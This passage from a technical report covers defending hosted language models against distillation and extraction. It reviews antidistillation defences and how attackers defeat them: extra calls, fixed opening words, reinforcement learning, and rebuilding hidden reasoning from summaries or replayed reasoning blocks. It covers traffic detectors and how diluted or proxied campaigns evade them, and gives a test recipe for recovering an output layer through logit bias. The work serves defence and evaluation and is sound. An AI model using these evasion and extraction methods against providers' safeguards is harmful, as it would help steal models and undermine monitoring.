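The query and data budgets are separate because a good prompt can be harder to get than another answer to it. An attacker with 5,000 prompts and 10,000 calls can resend a prompt if the first answer was wrong. Neither budget counts what the attacker does on their own computers, since the provider can't restrict it.

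Libon and colleagues applied this framework to antidistillation sampling, using the models from the original evaluation. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the student was Llama-3.2-3B, and the data budget was 5,231 GSM8K questions. They first kept the original budget of one call per question and deleted repeated text before training, which raised the student's accuracy well above the published figure. At the defence's higher strengths, the student had originally done worse than with no teacher data, but this cleaning alone made the data useful again.

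With two calls per question, the student nearly matched one trained on undefended answers at the three weakest of the five defence strengths tested. A usage limit that blocked the extra calls would also affect honest customers, because those who need a correct answer have to ask again if the defence makes the teacher wrong more often. Libon and colleagues therefore suggest giving the attacker as many calls as a customer would need. If a customer needed 1.5 calls per question on average, for example, the attacker would get about 7,850 calls for the 5,231 questions. At the higher strengths, the number of calls a customer would need was enough for the student to recover almost fully.

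They then changed one feature of the interface, letting the client supply the first word of the teacher's answer. With one ordinary opening word, the student gained about five more percentage points. The fixed opening made the teacher's next words more predictable, which left the defence fewer uncertain points to exploit. Some providers allow clients to supply the opening and others have withdrawn the feature, so the same defence could pass a test behind one API and fail behind another.

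*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses a passive student and an adaptive student, and gives the attacker no extra calls or new controls. The passive student learns equally from every answer. The adaptive student weights each answer in proportion to exp(η · v), where v estimates how much training on that answer would help on a separate set of problems, and η controls how selective the student is. Clear solutions therefore get much larger weights than pages of repeated tokens.

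They tested antidistillation sampling and a defence of their own that needs less computation, product of experts. Product of experts multiplies the teacher's probabilities by those of a weaker model, each raised to a power, so the teacher tends to avoid text that only a strong model would write. The table gives accuracies, rounded to whole percentages, and the time the teacher takes to write its answers.

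| Test | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.0× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

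On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only five. It also lowered the teacher's score by five points, so honest users lost as much accuracy as the adaptive attacker did. The untrained student scored 0.76%. The passive student gained 39% of the undefended teacher's advantage over it and the adaptive student gained 59%, compared with about 65% for students trained without any defence.

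The MATH results show why a test needs more than one control. Allouah and colleagues trained a student only on questions and final answers, and it scored 11.25% on MATH. The passive student scored 9% after training on the defended solutions, so an attacker would have done better to keep the final answers and discard the working. Even the undefended solutions added only about four points to the answer-only score. On GSM8K, the answer-only student scored just 3.43%, and nearly all the gain came from the working.

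The two teams seem to disagree about how much simple cleaning helps. Allouah and colleagues discarded answers with long repetitions or unexpected scripts, which gave the passive student only 2.6 extra points against antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues removed the repetitions but kept the rest of each answer, which often included a correct solution. Keeping those solutions probably explains much of the difference in results.

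Allouah and colleagues also found that the strength setting, λ, didn't carry over from one proxy to another. When they replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter one and left λ unchanged, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21%. A provider that changes the proxy therefore has to measure again how much accuracy users lose.

A defence can also make the teacher's responses less useful to customers without lowering its accuracy. Ma and colleagues published a defence that rewrites the teacher's solutions, and reported that it raised the teacher's GSM8K accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6% while cutting the student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. Allouah and colleagues found in the released data that the median solution had shrunk from 240 words to two, so a customer would still get the right answer but usually no explanation.

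### When the attacker keeps training

All these experiments stop once the student has learned from the teacher's answers, but an attacker could then train the student further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues compared several small open models on mathematics, using the same questions for distillation and reinforcement learning. The smallest student had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, and the others had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as their teacher. The scores are average accuracies on GSM8K and two harder sets, Minerva Math and MATH500.

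| Student | Untrained | Teacher's answers only | Reinforcement learning only | Both | Teacher's contribution after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% | 1.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% | 0.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% | 6.2 points |
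| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% | 6.8 points |

Students trained with both the teacher's answers and reinforcement learning did best in every case, so an attacker with enough computing power would probably use both. To see why the two work well together, Javaheri and colleagues let students try each question up to 128 times. The teacher's answers did more than reinforcement learning to increase the number of problems a student could solve at least once. Reinforcement learning then helped students solve those problems more reliably.

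The last column also shows how much the choice of student matters. For the three Qwen models, reinforcement learning without a teacher achieved nearly as much as the combination did, and a defence can't remove much when the student gains only half a point. Qwen models are poor subjects for this experiment because they are known to improve even when the rewards are partly meaningless.

Javaheri and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They first used a Qwen2.5-0.5B student, then repeated the two weaker settings with Llama-3.2-3B.

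| Data before reinforcement learning | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher data | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered answers | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Slightly altered answers | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Moderately altered answers | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Heavily altered answers | 13.1% | 34.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

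After reinforcement learning, the Qwen students trained on slightly or moderately altered answers caught up completely. The moderate setting had lowered the student's score by more than seven points before this stage, and an evaluator who stopped there would have judged the defence a success.

But the student trained without teacher data also caught up, finishing within a point of the others, so on average there was almost no advantage left for the defence to protect. The results on Minerva alone are slightly better evidence. There, students trained on unaltered, slightly altered or moderately altered answers all scored about 39%, compared with 36.9% for the student without teacher data.

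In the Llama experiments, by contrast, students trained on altered answers stayed about six points behind the one trained on unaltered answers, and ended below the student that had no teacher data. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a worse teacher, but they accept that the defence can work in some cases. Evaluations ought to include reinforcement learning, because the experiments show that it can erase a defence's apparent effect, though not that it usually will.

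### Rebuilding reasoning from summaries

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether a weak model could turn a reasoning summary and a final answer into a worked solution good enough to train on. The rebuilt solution can differ from the hidden one as long as a model can learn a useful method from it.

The researchers began with an open teacher model whose full solutions they could see. One model summarised about 8,000 of the teacher's solutions, and another, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, expanded the summaries back into full solutions. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B students on either the original or the rebuilt solutions, then applied reinforcement learning. They later repeated both stages with the same students on harder questions.

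| Training data | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher data, one round | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full solutions, one round | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt solutions, one round | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full solutions, two rounds | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
| Rebuilt solutions, two rounds | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

After one round, the student trained on rebuilt solutions did about as well on the two harder sets as the student trained on full solutions. On the easier GSM8K questions, it did worse than the student with no teacher. That shortfall was gone after the second round, but a gap of about two points had opened between the first two students on the harder sets. Longer training might widen this gap, but two rounds are too few to tell.

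Two further controls suggest that the useful information came from the summaries. Solutions that the weak model wrote without seeing the summaries gave the student no lasting benefit. Training on the unexpanded summaries didn't help after reinforcement learning either. A provider that tests only students trained on unexpanded summaries will therefore miss what an attacker could gain with the small extra step of expanding them.

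The team repeated the experiment with commercial models. They used the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 return, and obtained full traces for the first two by replaying reasoning blocks. Rebuilt solutions again gave results similar to full traces. Google had already closed that route, so the Gemini result could not be compared with full traces.

The student did no better with full traces from the commercial models than it had with the open teacher. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.8% on Minerva with Claude's traces and 21.9% with GPT-5 mini's, compared with 23.6% in the open experiment. This suggests that the student's small size limited the results. If it can learn only part of what a trace contains, it's poorly suited to detecting what a summary leaves out, and a larger student might benefit more from the full trace.

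All the useful results on rebuilding come from this one student. Qwen students scored the same whether they had full solutions, rebuilt ones or none, and the Gemma and Falcon models the team tried were too weak to start with. Limited computing power restricted reinforcement learning to students of at most 3 billion parameters, and every task was mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues expect the method to work for long programming tasks too, since agents return many summaries and intermediate answers, but they haven't tested this.

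### How Anthropic tested its own defences

Providers can run this experiment on their best models because they have the full traces and can train the undefended student without attacking anyone. Anthropic described such a test in section 5.1.1 of its August 2026 risk report. The report covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

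ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises the section. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it meets two conditions. The attacker must collect roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, and the student must improve on tests of abilities that Anthropic considers high-risk, in programming, hacking and biology. In these tests the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools.

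Anthropic tested two defences. One replaces the reasoning trace with a summary. The other changes the remarks an agent makes between tool calls, which can reveal much of the same reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rewrites each remark of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase.

Anthropic measured the effect of the defences by training base models, which have had no instruction training, on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains in programming and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. At the time, the defences covered only Claude Fable 5, and a bug had weakened the second defence on part of the service for a few days after launch. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

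The design's strengths are that it uses real transcripts and tests the abilities that worry Anthropic most, whereas the academic experiments mostly use school and competition mathematics. But Javaheri and colleagues list it among the evaluations that stop before reinforcement learning, so it may overstate the protection. The threshold of 10,000 transcripts is also far smaller than the millions of exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic has disclosed, so a defence that holds at the threshold could still fail against an attacker with a thousand times as much data.

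### A minimum reporting standard

Libon and colleagues want a stated threat model to be the minimum for any claim about such a defence, and Allouah and colleagues add the cost of running it and the quality of the text. Together with the findings on further training, their proposals suggest that a report on a student experiment should include the following:

- Attacker assumptions: the query budget, the data budget, the interface profile and any cleaning or weighting of the answers. At least one attacker should know about the defence and adapt to it. If the endpoint returns summaries, one should also try to rebuild the reasoning.
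- Controls: the scores of the teacher, the untrained student, a student trained on final answers alone and a student trained on undefended answers. The student must gain enough from the undefended answers for a defence to have something to remove.
- Further training: every student's score before and after the same amount of reinforcement learning, including the student without teacher data. The share of the teacher's advantage should use the control from the same stage.
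- Cost to honest users: the defended teacher's accuracy, the quality of its explanations and the extra time or money that each answer takes. The tests should cover tasks outside the one the defence targets, since a defence for mathematics might damage code.
- Uncertainty: the number of test questions, the number of repeated training runs and the spread between them.

Most published experiments include too little work to check whether chance could explain the difference between two students' scores. With 500 questions and scores near 68%, two students must differ by about six percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 5,000 questions, they must differ by about two points. Scoring both students on the same questions and comparing them question by question can reduce the required difference further.

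Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variation caused by randomness in training. Allouah and colleagues trained each student three times, and the standard error for one MATH result was 2.9 points on an average score of 9%. Javaheri and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-0.5B student with unaltered teacher answers and reinforcement learning in two nearly identical runs, and it scored 49.1% and 45.6% on GSM8K. A defence that appears to lower a student's score by three points in a single run may therefore have had no effect.

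## Detecting extraction in API traffic

A provider can look for signs of extraction in the queries it receives and block the accounts responsible. This leaves the model's answers unchanged, whereas altering them to make the model harder to copy also makes them worse for honest customers.

### Why single queries reveal little

*Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models* (Li, Yuan and colleagues) describes an attack that copies a model's medical knowledge. For each medical term, the attacker asks what it means, what types there are, what it does and what it is part of. One query asks what anaphylaxis is, which a nursing student might also ask.

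*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested two general anomaly detectors on individual queries. Each detector's score is how often it ranked a random attack query as more unusual than a random benign one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector, DATE, scored 49.5%. The other, which measures a query's distance from the centre of benign traffic, scored 70.1%, although it had scored over 97% on the task it was designed for.

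Detectors evaluate a traffic window, a batch of queries from one or more accounts, because signs too weak to detect in a single query can be detected across many. Suppose 10% of ordinary queries are medical and an attack raises the share to 15%. In a window of 100 queries, the expected number of medical queries rises from 10 to 15, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 3. In a window of 1,500, the expected number rises from 150 to 225, and chance typically moves the count by only about 12.

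### PRADA and SEAT

Juuti and colleagues designed *PRADA* (2018) for image classifiers. Many attackers at the time made synthetic queries by changing earlier images in steps of a controlled size. PRADA measures the distance from each new image to the nearest earlier one that the model put in the same class. An honest client's distances roughly follow a bell curve, whereas controlled steps make the distances cluster around a few values. Once a client has sent about 100 queries, PRADA statistically tests how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

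On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms and caught one attack after 120 queries, only 20 queries after the attacker had switched to synthetic images. On road signs, the threshold that caught every attack also raised many false alarms when a simulated car sent a series of pictures of a sign it was approaching. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that PRADA misses attackers who send natural images instead of synthetic ones, which is a larger gap.

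SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner introduced in 2021, counts pairs of similar queries within an account. It relies on extraction queries resembling one another in ways that honest queries usually don't, as Zhao and colleagues explain in their survey. In tests on images, it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.05% of benign accounts, and attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

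Neither PRADA nor SEAT worked on text when Liu and colleagues applied them in their original form. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign users and 49.0% of attackers, while SEAT flagged 14.3% of benign users and 15.0% of attackers.

### Comparing a window with benign traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector compares the whole window with past honest traffic. It works as follows:

1. A sentence encoder turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for queries with similar meanings.
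2. The detector draws a batch of past benign queries, the same size as the incoming window, and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of embeddings.
3. It repeats this with 20 benign batches and averages the results to get the window's score.
4. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold τ.

The estimate of the squared MMD is

MMD² = [1 / m(m − 1)] · Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n − 1)] · Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] · Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

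Here x₁ to x_m are the embeddings of the benign batch, y₁ to y_n are those of the incoming window, and Σ means a sum over all the pairs i and j. The function k scores the similarity of two embeddings:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between them. The score is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The detector averages the results for four values of σ, which it bases on the typical distance between benign queries.

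The first term is the average similarity within the benign batch, the second is the average similarity within the window, and the third is twice the average similarity between the batch and the window. If these averages are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.45, the squared MMD is 0.50 + 0.60 − 0.90 = 0.20. If the window contains ordinary traffic, all three averages are about the same and the result is close to zero.

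This signal weakens quickly when attack queries are mixed with ordinary traffic. If a fraction ρ of the queries in the window comes from an attacker, the expected squared MMD is ρ² times its value for a pure attack. In the example, it falls from 0.20 to 0.002 when the attacker sends 10% of the queries, and to 0.0005 at 5%.

The defender doesn't need examples of attacks to set τ. The detector compares the two batches in each of 1,000 benign pairs and sets τ at the 95th percentile of the results. With a single benign batch in step 3, the false-alarm rate on benign windows was 5.3%, close to the 5% expected from a 95th-percentile threshold. With 20 batches, it fell to 0.3%, because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons used to set τ.

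The team tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack and benign query sets, using windows of 1,500 queries. It also adapted older methods to use the same windows and embeddings. "Distance from centre" in the table is the score from the second anomaly detector in the single-query test, averaged over a window.

| Detector | False alarms | Detected at 5% share | At 10% | At 25% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
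| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Distance from centre | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

On five of the pairs, cutting the window from 1,500 queries to 100 reduced detection at a 10% share from 93.6% to 4.8%. The choice of encoder matters mainly for diluted attacks. Across five encoders, detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%, so a provider that updates its encoder needs to retest the detector.

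### What the public datasets leave untested

In 13 of the 14 pairs, the benign traffic is a benchmark dataset, such as film reviews or news articles. The other pair uses medical questions from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. Eight of the 14 pairs involve an attack on systems built on the early model BERT. A provider's traffic covers far more subjects and includes long conversations and tool calls, which the experiments leave out.

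The averages also hide large differences between pairs. At a 5% share, the detector caught every attack window on two pairs but only 4% of them on two others. In the hard cases, the attacker sent Wikipedia text to systems that answer questions about passages, and honest users of those systems also take their passages largely from Wikipedia.

Liu and colleagues split each benign dataset at random, so the queries that set the threshold and the queries that tested it came from the same source and period. Real traffic changes from week to week. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, ran a version of the MMD test on WildChat in date order, with thresholds from earlier weeks. The intended false-alarm rate was 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. The test caught 60% of simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts sent questions from a mathematics dataset,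 although those accounts made up at least 14% of the ones it monitored. Khilar used the MMD test as a baseline for a rival detector, and WildChat is consumer chat rather than API traffic, but these results are probably still a better guide to deployment than the 0.3%.

The detector also needs clean reference traffic. Replacing 5% of the benign pool with attack queries raised false alarms to 62.7% and cut detection at a 5% attack share to almost nothing, because the detector had learned to treat a mixture of honest and attack traffic as normal. A provider that updates its reference pool automatically could let queries from a long-running attack into it.

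Liu and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers on one dataset. The attackers chose queries that more closely resembled benign traffic, which lowered detection somewhat at a 5% share but not at 10% or above. This also made their copies about nine percentage points less accurate. Liu and colleagues say that stronger adaptive attacks remain possible.

### Base rates

Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is only 0.3%. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 windows a day, and attack queries make up 10% of the traffic in ten of them. The other 9,990 windows produce about 30 false alarms (9,990 × 0.003), and the ten with attacks produce about nine detections (10 × 0.937), so only about a quarter of the alarms are real.

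| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms a day | Detections a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 93.7% (10% share) | 30 | 9.4 | 24% |
| 0.3% | 59.0% (5% share) | 30 | 5.9 | 16% |
| 11.6% | 60% (Khilar's rerun) | 1,159 | 6.0 | 0.5% |

A team of analysts could review 39 alarms a day, but not 1,165. If the provider banned accounts automatically, it would make three wrongful bans for every correct one, even in the case shown in the first row.

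Waiting for a second alarm helps if false alarms are independent. With one window per customer per day, the first row's rates would give about one false double alarm every 11 days, while nearly nine of the ten attackers would still trigger two alarms in a row. But false alarms often aren't independent, because a customer who runs the same unusual job every night may trigger an alarm each time.

### Linking accounts

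The ten attack windows in this example contain 1,500 attack queries and 13,500 honest ones. If the provider knew which accounts had sent the attack queries, it could put all 1,500 in one window, where the attacker's share would be 100% and detection would be almost certain. Linking accounts therefore makes the content test much more powerful, which is why providers look for connections between accounts as well as unusual queries.

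Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing to link the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. Khilar notes that a fixed prompt gave away the largest campaign Anthropic has reported, in which more than 3,500 accounts all used that prompt.

The companies behind these campaigns make it difficult to link their requests. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. According to the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, the companies also used resellers that obscure information about the user, and they spread their requests over several providers. Each provider then sees only part of the campaign.

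Timing can reveal a connection even when payment details and addresses don't. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, gives the example of eight programs that share 40 accounts. Each program sends a request, waits for the answer and then uses another account, so at most eight requests are ever in progress. The accounts take turns, whereas independent users don't. A simple ratio measures this:

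R = Var(N) / Σᵢ Var(Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the number of requests in progress on account i, N is the total across all accounts, and Var is the variance, which measures how much a number fluctuates. R is 1 when the accounts are independent. If each of the eight programs is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, the variance of the total is 1.28 and the individual variances add up to 6.27, so R is about 0.2.

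Linking accounts by their timing works best when the provider already knows some of the accounts in a group. In live tests with 742 accounts, Khilar started with 20% of a group and ranked the other accounts by how closely their timing matched that of the known ones. For four ways of sharing accounts, a member of the group ranked above an unrelated account at least 92% of the time after 20 minutes. For others, it did so 64% to 81% of the time. Some campaigns can't be detected this way because their timing is identical to that of honest batch jobs.

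A provider can also test a suspected link between accounts by delaying the end of randomly chosen answers on one account by a fraction of a second and checking whether requests on the others start later as well. If they do, the same program probably controls both. Because the provider chose the delays at random, it can calculate exactly how often chance would produce such a pattern without knowing what normal traffic looks like.

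### Honest customers who look like attackers

One of the four groups that timing identified well was a simulated legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. Khilar writes that timing shows that accounts share machinery but doesn't show why they share it.

Content tests can also flag honest customers. Khilar's query-monitoring study included a detector that flags accounts whose queries shift towards the same topics. On 17 weeks of traffic not used to design it, the detector caught every campaign that sent mathematics problems from a dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 1.9% on ordinary traffic. But it also flagged honest customers every time they ran a standard mathematics benchmark from ten accounts. Khilar concludes that the detector responds to a coordinated change of topic rather than to extraction.

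Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. Khilar proves that if honest groups behave exactly like a campaign in a fraction π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of α can catch at most α/π of such campaigns. For example, if honest groups run benchmarks that are indistinguishable from a campaign in one week out of ten, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate can catch at most 10% of those campaigns. The limit is especially low when a company forwards its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, because those queries come from real users.

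An unconfirmed case from November 2026 shows how a detection error could affect a customer. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes an anonymous Hacker News post by someone whose company Anthropic had allegedly accused of distillation and given 24 hours to prove its innocence. The poster said that the company trained no models, and suspected that the accusation was triggered by the automated regression benchmarks it ran whenever it changed its AI settings. The poster did not publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November. The poster's explanation is plausible given Khilar's results, but nobody outside the two companies can check it.

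Anthropic says its classifiers often ban distillation accounts within two hours, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate were per account, a service with a million honest customers could wrongly ban up to 1,000 of them.

Linking accounts also reduces the privacy of people who never come under suspicion, because a provider has to compare everyone's payment cards or internet addresses to find matches. Some matches will be innocent, since colleagues may share a company card and students may share a university network. The MMD detector needs a store of past honest queries, which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to keep customers' data. Sharing evidence with other providers, as Anthropic does with technical indicators, could expose customers' information to more organisations. Liu and colleagues recommend limits on storage and access, human review before any enforcement, and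 a clear way to appeal. The timing method is less intrusive in that it doesn't require anyone to read or store prompts.

### Detection and leakage

A detection rate measures how well a provider monitors its traffic, not how much the endpoint leaks, because the attacker keeps every answer received before the alarm. For example, recovering a 784-pixel logistic regression model takes 785 queries, about half of one 1,500-query window, so a detector that caught every such attack would still raise each alarm too late. Turning off the detector wouldn't increase the information an endpoint returns per query.

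Anthropic's October estimate of how much less data distillers now harvest is more informative than a detection rate because it concerns what attackers obtain. Khilar measured this benefit to attackers more directly by training a small student model on the answers a campaign would have collected before its first alarm. At 1,640 queries a week, all three main detectors typically caught the campaign in the first week. Training on the answers collected by then raised the student's score on a school mathematics test by 8.8 percentage points, more than half of the 15.9-point gain from 10,000 queries.

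## Building a regression corpus of extraction tests

A provider can accidentally reopen a leak it has closed. Suppose its request validator, which checks each request before it reaches the model, refuses any request that combines logit bias with log-probabilities. A year later, an engineer rewrites the validator to support a new setting and leaves that rule out. Few honest customers combine the two, so nobody complains, and attackers can again extract the output layer.

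A regression is a fault that a change introduces into software that previously worked. Programmers guard against regressions with regression tests, which are stored checks with known correct results that run automatically after every change. A regression corpus for model extraction would contain tests of this kind for known attacks.

### Precedents in cryptography and fuzzing

Project Wycheproof has done this since 2016 for cryptographic libraries, the code that other programs use to encrypt and sign data. Its founders, then at Google, surveyed the research literature and turned most known attacks into tests. Bleichenbacher and Duong reported in *Project Wycheproof* (2016) that the first 80 or so tests had uncovered more than 40 security bugs, some of which exposed private keys.

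The invalid curve attack shows how such a test works. In some encryption schemes, two parties exchange points on an agreed curve. An attacker can send a point that isn't on the curve, and a library that calculates with it anyway may reveal part of its private key. The test only has to send a bad point and check that the library refuses it. It doesn't have to carry out the rest of the attack, which can't start if the library refuses the point.

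Wycheproof originally included programs that ran attacks against particular libraries. The maintainers removed them because the programs found flaws only after a library's developers had adopted the faulty code and perhaps released it (C2SP, *wycheproof*). The project now publishes inputs and expected results as data files in a fixed format, and encourages developers to run them on every change to their code. The same arrangement would suit extraction tests, since only the provider can test a serving system before release.

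Fuzzing shows how a corpus can grow. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to try to make it crash. Many fuzzers save any input that reaches code that earlier inputs missed, adding it to a corpus of inputs they alter to make new ones. When an input causes a crash, developers fix the fault and keep the input as a regression test.

Extraction tests can't always be this simple. A library either refuses the bad point or doesn't, but many extraction attacks succeed by degrees, depending on how many queries the attacker sends. An extraction test therefore needs a query budget and a measure of success as well as an input. Bleichenbacher and Duong point out that a library that passes their tests is safe from the attacks they cover but may still be vulnerable to others, and the same limit applies to extraction tests.

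### What existing tools test

Public tools that carry out extraction attacks mostly target classifiers. The *art.attacks.extraction* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documents three attacks. Copycat CNN and Knockoff Nets train a copy on the target's answers, and Knockoff Nets can adapt its choice of queries as it goes. The third attack, from Jagielski and colleagues, recovers an equivalent network when the target has a single hidden layer of ReLUs. Each attack returns a copied classifier, and the tester has to decide whether the target leaked too much.

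PrivacyRaven, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, simulates an attacker who sees only labels. It generates inputs, trains a copy on the target's labels, and can then retrain the copy on a selection of inputs. In the example output in Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020), the copy is 80% accurate and agrees with the target on 900 of 1,000 inputs. The tool omits equation-solving attacks, and Trail of Bits' catalogue entry, *PrivacyRaven*, lists the project as on hiatus. Dreadnode, another security company, documents a similar test for a fraud-detection model and scores it by fidelity.

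In *PINCH*, Hackett, Trawicki and colleagues (2022) automated the design and running of extraction attacks on deep-learning models. They note that the success of such attacks varies between models and datasets, often for unclear reasons, so a result on one test model may not hold for another.

Scanners for language models send many hostile prompts, but few are aimed at copying the model. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* describes a free tool with more than 190 probes. Its example data-leakage probes look for memorised training data and system prompts. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins for another scanner. The plugins closest to extraction try to make a model reveal its identity, system prompt or training data, and none of the descriptions mentions training a copy or recovering weights. ZAP's *Fuzz AI Files* describes lists of prompts, stored in the web-security scanner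 ZAP, that ask a model about its architecture and settings. A model can invent answers to such questions, so its answers are weak evidence of a leak unless the tester knows the correct ones.

The published guides cover the threat in more detail than how to test for it. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, the entry for extraction in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines extraction as collecting a model's answers and training a copy on them, which leaves out attacks that solve for weights. Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* matches the Promptfoo scanner's plugins to the catalogue and marks the category "AI Model Access" as a gap. The scanner's exfiltration checks concern personal data and prompts.

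OWASP, a nonprofit organisation for software security, has two guides to AI testing. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* lists model theft as a key threat to predictive models, but its detailed procedures cover other attacks, such as prompt injection. Its review of ten open-source tools, current to September 2024, lists only the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as testing for theft through queries. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, which reached version 1.0 in November 2025 (Srivastava, *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*), includes "Testing for Model Extraction" among its 32 tests. It is a written methodology, and its repository has no separate files of queries, target models or expected results.

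The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Extraction Defence Testing* is the closest in purpose to a regression corpus. It recommends simulating attacks against defences such as query limits and altered outputs, then measuring how much of the model an attacker can copy and how much the defences harm legitimate users.

None of these tools and guides provides a regression corpus dedicated to extraction from hosted models. The design below combines their methods with Wycheproof's and with the measurements used in extraction research. It is not an established standard and has no track record.

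### The record for one test

Each test needs a record that lets someone else rerun it and interpret the result. Without one, results are hard to compare even when two attacks have the same objective. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) raises this problem in research on model stealing.

The table defines ten fields and fills them in for a test of hidden-dimension recovery. The target is TinyStories-260K, the small open model whose output layer Chen and Gong extracted. It has a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64. The provider's policy in this example is to refuse any request that combines logit bias with log-probabilities.

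| Field | What it records | Entry for this test |
|---|---|---|
| Attack class | The kind of attack | Recovering the output layer (hidden dimension only) |
| Source | The paper, incident or bug report behind the test | Carlini and colleagues, 2024 |
| Interface profile | What the client controls and what the endpoint returns | The client sets logit bias; the endpoint returns one token and the top five log-probabilities |
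| Query generator and seed | The program that writes the queries, and the number that makes its random choices repeatable | Version 1, seed 1. Picks 96 story openings, one reference token and 128 other tokens. Sends 32 requests per opening, each adding 50 to the logits of the reference token and four others |
| Budget | The most the attacker may spend | 3,072 requests, each generating one token |
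| Component under test | The part of the system that should stop the attack | Request validator |
| Measure | What the tester calculates | The number of requests answered with log-probabilities and, if all are, the drop after the 64th singular value |
| Pass rule | The result that counts as a pass | The validator refuses all 3,072 requests because they combine the two settings |
| Expected result on a vulnerable build | What should happen with the defence switched off | The endpoint answers all 3,072 requests; the estimated dimension is 64, with at least a 100-fold drop |
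| Last review | When someone last checked the record | 5 December 2026 |

The size of the model determines the budget. Each request raises the logits of five tokens by the same amount, which should be enough to put them in the top five, and so gives four differences between logits. The 32 requests for each opening give 128 differences, so the 96 openings give a table of 128 rows and 96 columns. Both dimensions are larger than 64, so a successful attack produces 64 sizeable singular values and 32 close to zero.

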